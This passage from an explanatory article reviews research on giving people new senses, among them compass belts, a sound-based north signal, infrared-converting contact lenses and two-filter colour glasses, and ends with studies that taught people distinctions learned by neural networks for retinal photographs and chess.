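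The team also tested whether the belt helped people find their way back to a starting point. Participants walked a winding route of roughly 20 metres while remembering a series of numbers, then tried to return. Wearers did better with the belt after training, but the improvement was not statistically significant. König and colleagues suggest that the route was short enough for participants to rely mostly on the balance organs in the inner ear. In another study, a person who had become blind late in life improved at a larger-scale pointing task after training with the belt.

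Brain scans are also inconclusive. Before training, the vibration produced a clear response in one area that processes touch, and seven weeks later it did not. But this comparison pooled the wearers with the control group, who also wore a belt in the scanner, so the change might have come from having been scanned before rather than from wearing the belt for seven weeks. Sleep recordings provided better evidence of learning. On the first night after training began, wearers spent more time in rapid-eye-movement sleep, an increase the team associates with learning a skill. But another measure of brain activity during sleep fell when the team had expected it to rise.

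The belt gave vibration, a familiar sensation, a new meaning. It may also have changed how wearers experienced the space around them, but none reported sensing a magnetic field. The homing task does not show that the wearers gained a skill.

### Testing whether use becomes automatic

People usually hear where a sound comes from without working it out, but they have to interpret a compass needle. Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues (2022), in *Can perception be extended to a "feel of north"?*, argue that a feeling of north would have to be automatic in the way hearing is. Automatic use would not prove that people had such a feeling, because skilled readers also understand words automatically. But if people still had to interpret a signal for north deliberately, they could not yet have acquired a new sense.

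The NaviEar device imitates the sound of wind in the ears, which sailors use to judge the wind's direction. A sensor on the head controls a bubbling sound in headphones that leave the ears open. When the wearer faces north, both sides play at full volume. Turning east gradually silences the right side, and continuing to the south silences the left side too. Turning south by way of west silences the left side first, then the right.

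Ten people, including Witzel, trained for about five days while walking around Paris. Their tasks included pointing their heads in named directions and naming the direction that a sound represented. They became faster at all the tasks and more accurate at most of them. Witzel and colleagues also gave them four tests of automatic use before and after the training.

| Test | Expected if use were automatic | Result after training |
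|---|---|---|
| Naming or facing directions after the code was rotated by 90 or 270 degrees | Slower answers and more errors | Slower at naming directions, but no significant rise in errors |
| Noticing when the signal was distorted during a walk | About 90% correct | 62% correct, up from 55% |
| Walking straight for 9 metres while blindfolded | More help from the sound than before training | The sound helped, but no more than before |
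| Walking a set path while ignoring a misleading signal | Drifting in the direction of the error | No significant drift |

Guessing would score 50% on the distortion test, so people noticed little even after training. On the straight-line test, the sound helped people before they had trained, so they could evidently work out what it meant and use it as a compass. Training did not make this more automatic.

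The study had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and five days is a short time to learn a sense. But Witzel and colleagues argue that a true feeling of north would have produced large effects, and the effects they found were small or absent. Half the participants reported aftereffects. Some felt they could still hear the bubbles after taking the device off, and others were immediately aware of the compass directions for a few minutes. Even so, the evidence that the device gave them a new kind of experience is weak, though it clearly gave them a skill.

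### Reading a signal or perceiving through it

Sensory substitution devices deliver information from a missing sense through another one, such as camera images through the skin. Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray reviewed work on these devices and are sceptical that they have ever produced a new way of perceiving. As Witzel and colleagues explain, Deroy and Auvray compare using such a device to reading. Just as a reader learns what letters stand for, a user might learn that a certain pattern of vibration goes with a certain shape and then identify the shape from memory, without seeing anything.

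Schumann and O'Regan summarise the evidence for this view in *Sensory augmentation* (2017). Users succeed mostly with a few objects they already know, and are slower and less accurate than people using a natural sense. Even after months or years, some describe using deliberate strategies. Deroy and Auvray conclude that users gain "acquired cognitive extensions to existing perceptual skills".

Schumann and O'Regan thought the choice of signal was part of the problem. A buzz at the waist is an arbitrary code for north, so they used a sound that seemed to come from the north. They played a recording of a waterfall through headphones and adjusted it as the listener's head turned, to imitate how the head and outer ears alter a distant sound.

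In their first experiment, 27 blindfolded people sat on a motorised chair and trained for up to 45 minutes. During training, every real turn was 180 degrees, but the waterfall moved as though the chair had turned 90 degrees for one group and 360 degrees for the other. The researchers then switched the waterfall off, rotated people by various angles and asked them to indicate how far they had turned.

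The training changed people's answers even without the waterfall. In the group that had heard turns as too small, each extra degree of real rotation added 0.58 degrees to the estimate after training, down from 0.79 before. The other group's estimates rose by about 27 degrees, whatever the size of the turn.

This is better evidence of a change in perception than a questionnaire or a successful walk, because there was no signal left to read. However, the experiment changed people's existing sense of how far they had turned, and did not show that they could feel north. Witzel and colleagues add that the waterfall imitated natural sounds, so the brain may have treated it as a natural sound from the start. If so, the method would be hard to apply to a radar phase or a gas reading, which has no natural sound to imitate.

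### Three kinds of evidence

*Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* (Nardini, Scheller and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing new signals by combining measures of performance and brain activity with people's accounts of their experience. The performance tests would give people both a familiar and a new cue to the same information, such as sight and an artificial sound that both indicate where an object is.

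Suppose people's estimates have a typical error of σ₁ with sight alone and σ₂ with the sound alone, and the two errors are independent. The most accurate weighted average of the two has an error of

σ = σ₁σ₂ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Nardini and colleagues report that people quickly learn to combine a new signal with a familiar one and become more precise, though they often fall short of the best possible result. For example, if the familiar signal gives an error of 3 centimetres and a new sound gives an error of 4, the best possible combined error is 2.4 centimetres, while someone who ignores the sound will stay at 3. People also give the new signal less weight when it becomes less reliable.

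An improvement of this kind shows a skill, but people could achieve it by consciously averaging two estimates. People cannot help combining some highly familiar signals, even when they would do better to keep them apart. In the experiments that Nardini and colleagues cite, people did not combine new signals involuntarily.

Brain scans could show where the brain combines the new sounds with sight. In early data from one participant, software could use activity in the main hearing area to identify which new sound the person had heard, but any sound might produce that result. A more revealing result would be that an area that normally handles visual depth came to represent a single estimate based on both sight and sound, as happens with familiar depth cues.

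To study experience, the team interviews people in detail about particular moments. In their initial data, people often noticed the familiar cue and the new one in turn at first, but after training some experienced them together. This measure comes closer than the other two to capturing what a new sense would be like, though it is the hardest to check. Nardini and colleagues predict that with enough good training, a new signal will behave like a familiar one on all three measures, but nobody has yet shown this.

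### Infrared light seen as green, blue and red

Contact lenses can now make some infrared light visible. *Near-infrared spatiotemporal color vision in humans enabled by upconversion contact lenses* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes soft lenses containing tiny particles that absorb near-infrared light and give off visible light. The particles make up about 7% of a lens by weight, and the lens lets through more than 90% of light at most visible wavelengths, according to *Infrared Contacts Promise Super-Human Vision* in Optics and Photonics News.

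Volunteers wearing the lenses could tell where infrared light was coming from, recognise simple shapes and decode letters from a flashing source. They did better with their eyes closed, because near-infrared light passes through the eyelids more easily than visible light does.

A second version converts three infrared wavelengths into three colours, as Physics World reports:

| Infrared wavelength (nanometres) | Wavelength given off (nanometres) | Colour seen |
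|---|---|---|
| 808 | 540 | Green |
| 980 | 450 | Blue |
| 1,532 | 650 | Red |

The colours do not follow the order of the infrared wavelengths. The shortest infrared wavelength appears as green and the middle one as blue, although blue light has a shorter wavelength than green. Wearers therefore have to learn the code, as they would with a false-colour picture. They also cannot tell whether a patch of green is ordinary green light or infrared at 808 nanometres. Closing their eyes removes most of this ambiguity, but they then lose their ordinary view of the scene.

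In Humphreys's terms, the lenses extend sight to new wavelengths by converting them into visible ones. The retina still receives only visible light, so there is no reason to expect wearers to see a new colour. They gain a skill, and a familiar sensation takes on a new meaning. In mice wearing the lenses, infrared light produced the same kind of response in the visual cortex as visible light normally does, which fits this account.

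The skill is limited so far. The particles scatter light, which blurs fine detail, although the team also made glasses that give a sharper image. The lenses also need fairly bright infrared sources, such as the LEDs in the experiments, partly because a photon at 980 nanometres carries less than half the energy of one at 450 nanometres. A particle must therefore absorb at least three infrared photons to emit one blue one, which happens much less often in dim light.

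The broadcaster DW mentions rescue work in poor visibility as a possible use, but says many critics consider night-vision devices easier to use and much more powerful. The lenses would also not show the body heat of a person by an unlit road, as a thermal camera does, because warm bodies radiate most strongly at around 9,500 nanometres, far beyond the longest wavelength the lenses convert.

### Different light for each eye

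In *Enhancing human color vision by breaking binocular redundancy* (2017), Gundlach, Frising and colleagues tried to increase the number of colours people can distinguish without adding new wavelengths. Each eye reduces a spectrum to three values, and both eyes have the same three types of cone cell, so the second eye adds almost no information about colour. The team therefore built glasses with a different filter for each eye.

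The filters divide the short-wavelength cone's range, about 390 to 530 nanometres, between the two eyes. One filter removes light below 450 nanometres. The other removes light from 450 to 500, plus a band of red from 630 to 680 so that white objects look similar to both eyes. Together, the two eyes then work roughly as if they had four types of cone.

To test the glasses, the team found a purple on a phone screen and a purple on an old cathode-ray monitor that looked identical but had different spectra. The two purples looked different through either filter. A single filter over both eyes could also have made them look different, but it would have made at least as many other pairs of colours look the same. With a different filter for each eye, two colours become indistinguishable only if they look the same through both filters.

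Gundlach and colleagues estimated the filters' overall benefit by simulating millions of pairs of random spectra. They divided the number of pairs that looked identical without the filters by the number that looked identical to each eye with them. This ratio was as high as about 15, though they consider it accurate only to within a factor of two. They assumed that a person can tell two spectra apart if either eye sees a difference, so the ratio measures the information that reaches the eyes, not what people can do with it.

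These glasses may come closest to producing a new experience. With both filters on, the team saw a colour that differed from what they saw through either filter alone or with no filter. But this was an informal observation by the people who designed the glasses. When the two eyes receive different colours, people often see a shimmer or an alternation between the two. The team did not test whether this effect explained what they saw.

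A colour-matching experiment could help distinguish these possibilities. People with ordinary vision can match any colour by adjusting three coloured lights, sometimes adding one of them to the colour being matched. If wearers needed a fourth light to match a colour in both eyes, they would be using the extra information. They might still be noticing a shimmer, so the researchers would also have to ask what the mismatches looked like.

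Wearers could tell the two purples apart without any new sensory experience, by closing one eye and then the other. The filters also work only with visible light, so they could not help anyone tell the leaf from the matching green paint described earlier.

### Learning what a model distinguishes

People can also try to learn the distinctions a model makes, without a new signal. Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and their colleagues tried this with photographs of the retina. Neural networks can identify a patient's sex from these photographs, which eye specialists had not known how to do.

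The researchers trained a network to tell male from female eyes in photographs, looked at maps of the areas it relied on and wrote down 14 possible differences. They confirmed nine of these in one set of new photographs, and five of those nine in another. In male eyes, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic nerve was darker. The team taught these features to 26 people with training in ophthalmology, who had previously done no better than guessing and did much better afterwards.

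The maps alone did not provide this knowledge. They suggested where to look, and the researchers then had to propose what the difference might be and test it without the network. Nine of the 14 suggestions failed at some stage, so people who had learned directly from the maps would have learned much that was wrong. The other five are real differences between eyes, but this doesn't prove that the network used them.

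In the work with four grandmasters mentioned earlier, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in the chess program AlphaZero by searching its embeddings for directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. The grandmasters solved a set of puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, and then attempted new ones.

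All four grandmasters did better on the new puzzles. They received no verbal definition of the concepts, so examples can sometimes teach a distinction that has no name. But no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's moves, and four people are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

Both studies dealt with the embedding gap, and the chess study also dealt with the word gap. Neither involved a sense gap, because the eye specialists could see the photographs and the grandmasters could see the board. Both groups gained a skill, and perhaps began to notice things they had overlooked, but they did so with ordinary sight.

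To teach people the distinctions a radar model makes, engineers would first have to convert the signal into something people can see, hear or feel. The NaviEar results suggest that people can use a converted signal without gaining a new sense, by working out what the sound means. But practice cannot recover a distinction that the conversion has lost, such as the direction of movement when a single loudspeaker plays the radar signal.
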